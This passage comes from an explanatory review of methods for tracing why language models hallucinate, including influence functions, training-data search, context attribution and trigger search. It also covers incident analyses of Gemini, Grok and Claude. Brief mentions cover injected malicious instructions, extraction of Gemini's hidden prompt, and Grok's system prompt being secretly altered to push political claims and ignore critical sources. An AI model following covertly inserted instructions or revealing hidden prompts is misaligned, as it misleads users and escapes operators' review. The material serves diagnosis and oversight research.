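| Fault | What the training data contain | Change that should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | Text that makes the false claim | Remove or correct that text |
| Missing fact | Little or nothing about the truth | Add text that states it |
| Crowding out | The truth, and a much more common pattern that resembles it | Add more of the rare pattern, or remove some of the common one |

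An investigator can also check for crowding out quickly, without retraining, by deleting "singer" from the prompt. If Kim Jong Un remains about as probable as before, the word had little effect.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied 1,592 questions that a model with 8 billion parameters got wrong. They searched its 365 million training passages for those that most influenced each wrong answer. For 28.5% of the answers, they found a passage that supported what the model had written. Many of these answers were not really errors. The model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, for example, while the answer key listed only "comedian". Most of the influential passages matched the question only in part, for instance by sharing a name, which suggests that the model was usually guessing from partial information.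 The search may have missed some supporting passages, so 28.5% may be too low, but false statements learned from the training data do not seem to explain most of these errors.

### How influence functions work

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to leave it out, train the model again and compare the outputs. Nobody can do this for each of several billion documents. An influence function estimates the result using only the model that already exists. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics into machine learning. For a training example z and an output φ, such as the probability of "Amsterdam", the estimate is

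change in φ if z is left out ≈ (1/n) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training examples.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It describes how the penalty on that example would change if each weight changed slightly, and therefore which way z pulled the weights.
- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place and leaving out z moves them little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.
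- ∇φ describes how the output changes with each weight.

The formula comes from giving z a little extra weight, ε, in training. At the best parameters, the weighted loss gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε shows that the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of ε. Leaving out z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the minus signs cancel and the parameters change by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).

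A model with one parameter can illustrate the formula. A shop sells notebooks at €2 each, and the model predicts the total on a receipt as θ times the number of notebooks. It trains on four receipts. Two receipts are each for one notebook at €2, one is for two notebooks at €4, and one is a misprint that charges €9 for two notebooks. The loss on each receipt is half the squared error. The average loss is lowest at θ = 3, so the trained model predicts a price of €3 for one notebook instead of the correct €2.

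To find out how much the misprint contributed, an investigator needs three numbers. The output is θ itself, so ∇φ = 1. The Hessian is the average of the squared quantities, (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The gradient on the misprint is (3 × 2 − 9) × 2 = −6. The estimated change is then

¼ × 1 × (1/2.5) × (−6) = −0.6

Without the misprint, the price should drop to €2.40. The same calculation gives +0.4 for the correct receipt for two notebooks, so leaving that receipt out would make the answer worse. The formula therefore correctly identifies the misprint as the source of the error.

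The formula gets the size wrong, however, because it keeps the curvature of all four receipts, 40% of which comes from the misprint. Retraining without the misprint gives exactly €2. The error hardly matters for one document among billions, but repeated documents create a related problem. If the training data contained a thousand copies of each receipt, leaving out one copy of the misprint would lower the price by only 0.06 cents, but leaving out all thousand would still correct it to €2. An investigator who looks at one document at a time can therefore miss a widely repeated falsehood.

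Readers also need to check the sign convention, because it differs between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures how adding weight to z changes the loss on a test example, so a positive score means that z is harmful. Other papers measure the effect of removing z, so a positive score means that z supported the output.

### Approximating the Hessian

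A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too large to store, let alone invert. The formula also assumes that training reached an exact minimum. Developers usually stop before that, so the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and the inverse may not exist or may give meaningless results. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy: replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and add a small positive number to its diagonal. This makes the calculation stable, but it no longer estimates quite the effect of leaving out an example.

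*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations that differ in how they treat curvature. All three compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random mixing, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. They then score a training example by the angle between its gradient and the output's gradient, ignoring length so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate.

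GradSim ignores it. It replaces H with the identity matrix and compares the compressed gradients directly, which makes it the cheapest.

Chang and colleagues' TrackStar estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together across the training examples and the questions. It reduces the weight of gradient directions that many questions share. If every question has the form "X was born in", this keeps the method from selecting sentences just because they share that wording.

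K-FAC approximates curvature one layer at a time, using one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the full Hessian has 10¹² entries. Each of the two K-FAC matrices has a million. The approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, which is only roughly true. A refinement, EK-FAC, partly corrects for this but requires another pass through the data.

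*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply EK-FAC influence functions to large language models. It cautions that its scores concern pretraining, so they help explain how the model became able to give a response, but not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

Even the approximations take a lot of computation or storage. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample of 5 million documents. Chang and colleagues covered a full training set, but their compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

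### What an exact match proves

Searching for text takes much less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the entire training data of OLMo, a family of fully open models. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

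The tool is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each position in the answer, one lookup finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones, then keeps the matches made up of the least common words, at most about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool displayed training pages with the same words. For most pretraining documents, the user can also get the original web address and judge whether the source is reliable.

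A match means the model's training data contained those words. If an entire false claim matches a page that makes the same claim, the investigator has good reason to suspect that the model learned the falsehood from its training data. But the model might have written the same sentence without that page, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes or as supporting evidence. In the Valkenaar example, the phrase "was born in Amsterdam" could match accurate biographies of many other people.

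The part of an answer that matches the training data may also not be the part that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's share would be small in any case because decisions are short, but an investigator who counted matches would learn little about why the model made its decision.

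The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code after renaming the variables. The tool worked well on fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. The tool could miss a paraphrased falsehood in the same way.

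### Supporting passages and influential passages

Keyword search is a middle option between exact matching and influence functions. The standard method, BM25, ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model, yet it beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. Chang and colleagues scored each method by averaging 1/rank of the first supporting passage, so a method that always ranked a supporting passage first would score 1. BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

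TrackStar did better than BM25 at finding passages that affect the model. One more training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11% for passages retrieved by TrackStar and 0.83% for those retrieved by BM25. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because an extra training step moves the weights along the same gradient that TrackStar compares. Still, the difference is large and makes sense. A page that states a fact may have little effect if the model has already learned the fact from other pages, while a page that never mentions the fact can make a particular name or country more likely in general.

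Ruis and colleagues had similar trouble finding supporting documents with EK-FAC. They looked for the answers to 40 factual questions among the 500 most influential of their 5 million documents. They found the answers to 55% of the questions for a model with 7 billion parameters, and to 30% for a model with 35 billion, which was tested on more obscure questions. For arithmetic and algebra, they almost never found the answer. The influential documents often demonstrated a method instead, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. An investigator tracing a wrong calculation should therefore look for documents that teach a faulty method as well as ones that contain the wrong number.

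### The removal test of November 2026

None of these results establishes whether the high-ranking documents are the source of the model's knowledge. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could identify as having a certain property from a training corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. When only the first model learned the property, they knew the removed sentences were responsible. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences near the top.

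The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The models used the old GPT-2 design and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To isolate each property, the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. The table gives the best result among the three approximations on the largest models.

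| Property | Example | Removed sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | Up to 30% |
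| Facts, mixed corpus | Warsaw, capital, Poland | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital, Poland | Up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did slightly better on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. BM25 found the removed sentences perfectly for reflexive pronouns. It did worse than the influence functions on facts, but the comparison was unfair. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ in one word, so after the subtraction BM25 was searching only for "France". It did much better when it searched with the whole correct sentence.

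For facts, 26% is far better than chance, given that each ranking covered about five million sentences. But an investigator who read the top ten would find only two or three sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two. Ignoring the length of the gradients also gave extra weight to a single name in a very short text, so 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

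The retraining also revealed a more basic problem for this view, which is that many facts had no small set of supporting sentences whose removal would have changed the answer. The Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The new model, trained without the supporting sentences, failed on only 261 of these, so roughly 60% survived. Some supporting sentences probably slipped through the filter, and the researchers had chosen to keep sentences that mentioned only a very common name, such as France. A model can also guess a fact from related ones. The new model got some facts right that the first had got wrong, in part because removing sentences about Warsaw made it less likely to choose Warsaw over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

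The experiment tested only true facts in small models, each trained once. Other attribution methods should still meet its standard, because it establishes the cause independently before testing whether a method can find it.

### Newer proposals

Several recent methods try to improve on the standard influence function. Li and colleagues use activations and their gradients instead of the gradients of all the weights. For each example, they record the activations at the last token of the prompt and the direction in which changing the activations at the first token of the response would make that response more likely, then compare these records. On the planted errors about silver and Canada, between 88% and 98% of the 100 top-ranked examples were false, compared with 28% to 43% for the standard influence function.

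The task was easier than it sounds because the hundred false examples closely resembled each other, and a search for "Na" would have found many of them. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the top-ranked examples, so the result shows that their method finds similar examples very well, but not that it can identify which of them influenced the output.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two copies of the model and train one for ten steps towards the generated text and the other for ten steps away from it. They count the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies as the most influential. To test this, they retrained the model from scratch without the top 20, 50 and 100 passages, which made the generated texts less likely than removing the passages chosen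 by BM25 or TrackStar did. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four texts from a small model. The method also ranks passages only by the size of the difference, so it doesn't show whether a passage supported the text or worked against it.

Another problem is that the standard formula explains one particular string of words and therefore tends to find documents with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction in the model's activations that stands for a concept:

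influence on concept v = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where f_v(x) is how strongly the concept is active on a prompt x. They fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half bad, such as dangerous medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They then removed the examples with the most influence on a concept such as "evil" and retrained. This reduced the bad behaviour more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did, at nearly the same cost. A much simpler version, which just measures how active the concept is on each training example, was about 20 times faster and often nearly as good. For hallucinations, an investigator could use the "known answer" features found in Claude as the concept, and look for the training examples that make them fire too readily. Kowal and colleagues did not test this.

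Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affect whether a model abstains. In one example that scored as discouraging abstention, the question was whether two obscure pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the sample response confidently compared them. The researchers used these scores to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, changed it, and retrained four open models from the same starting point.

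Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses worked much better. The models abstained more on unanswerable questions when the new responses declined to answer, and less when they gave answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect, so the ranking is useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. But influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deletion, and the weak, inconsistent results of deletion here are a strong reason not to treat a high score as proof that an example, as written, caused the behaviour.

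### Tracing and explaining images

The reversal used for text also works for pictures. An investigator can adjust an image generator until it forgets a generated picture, then check which training pictures it has become worse at reconstructing from noise. This is too slow for routine use, so Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a system to imitate the slow method's rankings by placing pictures that influence each other close together. The system finds the influential training pictures in a few seconds, at least 2,500 times faster than existing methods, and works even for Stable Diffusion. Because it learns from the slow method, it is likely to reproduce that method's mistakes.

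Ranking training pictures by influence always puts one first, even if no single picture mattered much. If an image is a mosaic of training patches, as in Kamb and Ganguli's small networks, an extra trouser leg may have no single source. The clearest exception is a memorised image, which is a near-copy of one training picture. If the same prompt keeps producing almost the same picture from different random starts, the picture may be memorised, and the investigator should search the training data for a match. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, using captions of the most heavily duplicated training pictures, and recovered about a hundred near-copies. A deepfake investigator could use the same check to find out whether a supposedly new photograph of a politician is an old one that the model memorised.

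When the training data are unavailable, examples can still help to explain a model. *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025) passes a set of chosen pictures, called anchors, through the model. It measures how well each anchor fits the model's internal representation (the intrinsic criterion) and how closely the model's output resembles the anchor (the extrinsic criterion). For both criteria, the cutoff between a good and a poor fit comes from pictures that the model generated. These cutoffs divide the anchors into groups, and a selection algorithm picks a few typical or contrasting anchors from each group for a person to look at.

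Huang and colleagues tried this on a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, after training it on 4,000 handwritten 0s. Some anchors showing other digits fitted the internal representation well, but the model rebuilt them to look like 0s, which they call "model delusion". Some handwritten 1s fitted the representation poorly, but the model still rebuilt them accurately.

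The anchors need not be training pictures, so PXGen shows which pictures the model treats as alike but doesn't identify which training data led it to do so. Huang and colleagues present PXGen as a black-box method, but the intrinsic criterion in this experiment used the output of the model's encoder. A user who sees only the finished pictures from a commercial image service could not calculate that criterion.

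## The view that the cause lies in the prompt, the documents or the running system

This view holds that the prompt, the retrieved documents and the running system explain many fabrications better than the model's weights or training data do. The weights and training data stay the same from one request to the next, so if a chatbot gives the right registration deadline on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday, something else must account for the difference. It could be the wording of the question, the pages a search tool retrieved, the random draws during sampling, or the software and hardware that run the model.

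Causes in the prompt, the documents or the running system are much easier to test than causes in the training data. An investigator can delete a sentence from a prompt and run the model again in seconds, while properly testing the effect of a training document requires training a new model. Correction can also be quick, since an operator can remove a bad page from the search results or undo a faulty update the same day.

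### Removing parts of the input

Context attribution estimates which parts of the prompt or supplied documents led to an output. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from finding citations, which are passages that support a statement. Context attribution looks for the text that caused the statement, whether or not that text supports it. If the model misread a sentence, nothing in the document will support the answer, but context attribution may still identify the sentence.

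The ContextCite method splits the supplied text into sentences and deletes a random selection of them. It then computes the probability the model assigns to its original answer, or to one statement in it, when the prompt contains only the remaining sentences. It converts this probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1 and changes in them don't add up well near those limits. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

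Suppose a search tool gives a model three sentences about Hendrika Valkenaar:

- "Hendrika Valkenaar studied mosses."
- "Her family moved to Utrecht when she was two."
- "She later taught at a school in Utrecht."

The model falsely answers that she was born in Utrecht. There are only eight combinations of the three sentences, so an investigator can try them all. In these invented results, the sentence about mosses never makes a difference, which leaves four cases.

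| Sentences about Utrecht in the prompt | Probability of "Utrecht" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | −1.99 |
| The school | 27% | −0.99 |
| The family's move | 62% | 0.49 |
| Both | 82% | 1.52 |

Adding the sentence about the family's move raises the log-odds of "Utrecht" by 2.48 without the sentence about the school and by 2.51 with it, so the move sentence has a weight of about 2.5. The school sentence has a weight of about 1.0, and the sentence about mosses has a weight of 0. A weight of 2.5 multiplies the odds of "Utrecht" by about 12, so the model apparently treated the place the family moved to as the birthplace. The investigator could check this by changing "Utrecht" to "Zwolle" only in the move sentence and seeing whether the answer also changes to "Zwolle".

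Real documents are longer, but usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement. ContextCite therefore fits its weights with LASSO, a method that sets most of them to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. Even with 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included deleting one sentence at a time and using the model's attention weights. Attention did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, and ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

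Random deletion also helps when two retrieved pages give the same wrong deadline and removing either one alone does not correct the answer. About a quarter of the random selections lack both pages, so the fit captures their effect and divides it between them. However, a weighted sum cannot show that either page is enough to cause the error, so the investigator should still remove both together. If no sentence scores highly, the statement probably came from the model's own weights.

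ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services do not reveal. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) presents a method that uses only prompts and outputs. It runs many altered versions of the prompt and uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, to measure how far each output is from the original output. It then fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, giving more importance to versions close to the original prompt.

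The method also works on models that edit photographs. Given variations of the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the model produced snowy scenes only when the word "snowing" was kept. This is an easy case because snow changes most of the picture, whereas an error such as a sixth finger changes very little.

### Triggers that reproduce an error

Deleting parts of a prompt shows which parts mattered in that prompt. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations of tokens that trigger the same false statement in many different prompts. It calls these combinations subsequences, because the tokens keep their order but need not be adjacent.

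They argue that no model can leara separate continuation for every possible text, so it often relies on a few tokens and neglects the rest. A hallucination occurs when the tokens associated with a false continuation outweigh those associated with the true one. In their example, the open model Olmo-7B has to name a successful singer born in New York, given that the name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model tends towards Elton John, who is English. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, because John wrote songs for the film.

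The strength of an association between a subsequence s and a false phrase o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those whose prompts contained "Lion", "King" and "El", Ψ would be ln 20, or about 3. Sun and colleagues show that, if the subsequences are independent, the log-probability of the false phrase is a baseline plus the sum of all these associations. A strong trigger would then account for errors such as naming Kim Jong Un as a North Korean singer. The model guesses when nothing in the prompt is strongly associated with any answer, as with Valkenaar's birthplace.

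The independence assumption is doubtful because subsequences overlap ("successful singer" contains "singer"). A theory that covers strong triggers, weak triggers and no triggers also rules out very little, so the evidence for it has to come from the tracing algorithm.

The algorithm makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "Raymond" with "Robert", and checks which variants still produce the false phrase. It scores each token individually by its association with that phrase and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every remaining token, keeps the 20 best pairs, and builds longer combinations in the same way.

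To test the triggers, Sun and colleagues kept half of the prompt's tokens and filled the gaps in four ways, including with random tokens and with text from another model. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, the original false phrase reappeared 46.5% of the time when they chose the tokens with the new algorithm, and 19.8% when they used attention weights. With Olmo-7B, the phrase reappeared 42.5% of the time with the new algorithm and 27.5% with the next best method. The comparison favours the new algorithm because it searches for nearly the same thing that the test measures. But the results show that half of a prompt, surrounded by unrelated text, is often enough to reproduce an error.

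Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had no web access, to summarise a paper and supplied only a link to a preprint from October 2014. It described a different and much better-known paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". Parts of the web address and digits from the preprint's number triggered the error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when gibberish surrounded a similar link. This diagnosis is useful to a user, who can correct the error by pasting in the paper's text.

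Olmo's training data are public, so the researchers could also check where the associations came from. The more often training documents with a trigger also contained the false phrase, the more reliably the trigger reproduced the error, with a correlation of 0.72. The prompt and the training data can therefore both be part of the explanation. But a trigger that can produce an error may not have caused it in the original prompt. To find out, an investigator would have to replace only the trigger in that prompt and see whether the false phrase disappears.

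### False statements in the supplied text

The same false document can mislead one model and not another. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of open models of similar size trained on the same text. Each pair had a Pythia model, which uses attention to look back at every earlier token, and a Mamba model, which uses a state-space design that carries forward a running summary of fixed size.

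The test covered 111 simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The researchers placed a false version, such as Sydney, among unrelated true statements, then asked each model for the fact. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood when the text was 31 lines long. It omits the two smallest models, which often failed to use a planted statement even when that statement was the only source of the answer.

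| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

Even on facts that both of the largest models answered correctly without any text, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. Mamba could also use correct information from the texts. When the planted statement was true and the model could not answer correctly without it, the 790-million-parameter Mamba answered correctly in all 14 cases and the largest Mamba in 7 of 8.

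Without any supplied text, both of the largest models answered only 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly. Replacing attention therefore made no visible difference to missing knowledge, although scores this low would have made a difference hard to detect.

The prompts began with two worked examples that asked for answers only from the text. A model that repeated "Sydney" was therefore doing as instructed, so the experiment partly measures how well models follow instructions. Mamba's resistance to the text would be a fault if the text were right and the model's memory wrong. The models were also small, had no chat training, and differed in more than their use of attention. Still, a false line was often enough to override a fact the model had learned. Evidence that Claude can give the correct Michigan deadline from memory would therefore not rule out the page it retrieved as the cause of a wrong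 answer.

### Errors that lead to further errors

The false line can also come from the model itself, when it makes a mistake early in an answer. Sadi and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes with three chat models, using 111 answers to obscure questions. In each answer, the model had stated a wrong fact and based at least one further claim on it. The researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

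When the researchers replaced the early mistake with the correct fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop is weak evidence that the models had the correct information and that the early mistake kept them from using it, because substituting a different wrong fact worked about equally well. Among the 97 answers that allowed a comparison, 60.8% had no later error after the new wrong fact and 54.6% had none after the correct one, a difference well within chance. When asked for the fact alone, the models got it right for only 2 of the 111 answers.

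Selection may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had chosen these answers because they contained later errors, so almost any new continuation would tend to contain fewer. They did not compare continuations from the corrected fact with new continuations from the original wrong fact. For Valkenaar, an investigator could sample 50 continuations after "Amsterdam" and 50 after "Deventer". If a job at a botanical garden appears only after "Amsterdam", the first error led to it. If the model invents such a job after either town, the false birthplace affected at most which city's garden the model named.

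### Models trained to diagnose errors

Checking a long answer against its source takes time, so researchers have trained models to do it. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HDM-4B-RL, a 4-billion-parameter model. Given a source text, a question and an answer, it returns a verdict, an explanation, a list of the false passages and a corrected answer.

The researchers made 18,453 training examples from Wikipedia articles. In about a third of them the answer contained a hallucination. To create these, they changed details (a red rose became a pink one), altered a step in a chain of reasoning, or deleted information from the source that the answer needed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

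R = 1.0 × structure + 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × location

The structure term checks that the report has the required parts, the verdict term checks whether the model judged the answer correctly, and the location term measures how well the passages the model marked match the false ones. Nothing in the reward checks whether the explanation is right, and the researchers did not score the explanations in their tests either.

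On seven sets of test data, HDM-4B-RL had an average detection score of 79.7 out of 100. Lynx-8B, an earlier specialised model twice its size, scored 77.3, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 82.6. Lynx-8B scored higher on the HaluEval benchmark, 87.0 to 84.0, although the abstract reports that the new model surpassed earlier detectors there. In a test on 285 faulty summaries, HDM-4B-RL recognised 92% as faulty, but a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. HDM-4B-RL did worse at locating the false sentences, scoring 59 out of 100, and only about half of the passages it listed were exact quotations from the summary.

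Even a correct explanation from HDM-4B-RL would show only why an answer is unfaithful to its source, not why the model wrote it, because HDM-4B-RL never examines or runs that model. For example, the explanation might be that the source describes a move to Utrecht but gives no birthplace. HDM-4B-RL is more useful for locating a false statement, which an investigator can then trace with ContextCite. In *Attributive Reasoning for Hallucination Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trace errors from the internal signals of the model that made them, using a benchmark with eight categories of hallucination.

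### Gemini's historical images

The user's prompt is often only part of what a model receives, and the operator's software can also change the output. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of historical figures and got people who did not fit the period or role. The Washington Post (2024) reported that a request for a Founding Father of America produced Native American, Black and Asian men, and a request for a pope produced an Indian woman. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

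Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two explanations to the newspaper. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing them, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or the system might have generated more images than it displayed and prioritised those showing people with darker skin. *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), an Ars Technica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, favoured the first explanation. OpenAI had used that technique in 2022, and someone had reportedly persuaded Gemini to describe it, although a chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence.

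In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. His account explains what Google intended, but "tuning" could have meant adding terms to prompts, selecting among finished images, or training the model further. The Associated Press report carried by WSVN called the account a "partial explanation".

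Outsiders could find the symptom and narrow down the cause. For example, they could request an image of a person holding a sign that repeats the whole prompt. Hidden terms might then appear on the sign, though their absence would prove little. Outsiders could not see images that the system generated but never displayed, so only Google could confirm the cause, by switching off each step separately.

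### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one exchange that began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. Other users had asked about video games or a streaming service.

This pattern was strong evidence that something common to all the requests had probably changed, and the system prompt was the obvious candidate. A misread page or a gap in the training data would mainly affect questions on one subject, but here one subject appeared in answers to many unrelated questions within hours. The news site Cheddar reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck looked into it herself by sharing a photograph with Grok.

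xAI then announced that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its review process and that it had reversed it. The timing fits this explanation well. Outsiders could infer that an instruction had changed, but only xAI could read it and find out who had changed it.

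Three months earlier, users had found a similar cause because they could read Grok's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that they spotted an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI cofounder confirmed that an employee had added it without asking for approval.

Publishing prompts helps with diagnosis only if the record is complete. In July 2025 xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt for antisemitic replies from Grok, but the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line was missing from the history of the company's published prompts.

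### Three faults in the software behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

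On 25 August a configuration error began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. The symptom alone would not have been enough to identify the cause, because training data had caused other cases in which Claude replied in the wrong language. Anthropic undid the configuration change on 2 September.

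The third fault is the most instructive for diagnosis. To speed up sampling, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. Suppose a model assigns "Warsaw" a 95% probability as Marie Curie's birthplace. If the software drops "Warsaw", it has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 5%, and the answer will be false even though the network's calculation was right. An attribution graph would show the network correctly arriving at "Warsaw", and a search of the training data would find no false document.

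Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

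Users' reports prompted the investigation, but an individual user could hardly have found the causes. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a user would have needed about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The configuration error and the compiler bug did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so a well-equipped outsider could have sent the same prompts through one of those services and through Anthropic, then compared the error rates. A consistent difference would have suggested that the fault was in the running system rather than the model, but it would not have identified the faulty line of code.

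## The view that the model can report the cause

A user who can't see a model's weights, training data or system prompt can still ask it why it gave a false answer. If the model wrongly said that Hendrika Valkenaar was born in Amsterdam, it might correctly explain that it had no information about her and guessed a large Dutch city. It might instead fabricate again and say that several biographies mention Amsterdam. Both replies are likely continuations of a conversation in which somebody asks for reasons, and the model generates them token by token, just as it generated the birthplace.

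This is the main objection to asking a model for the cause, but it doesn't prove that self-explanations are always wrong. While a model generates its explanation, its attention layers can read activations from earlier in the conversation, including those that produced the answer. Some information about the cause may therefore be available, and researchers have tested whether models use it.

### How Claude explained its arithmetic

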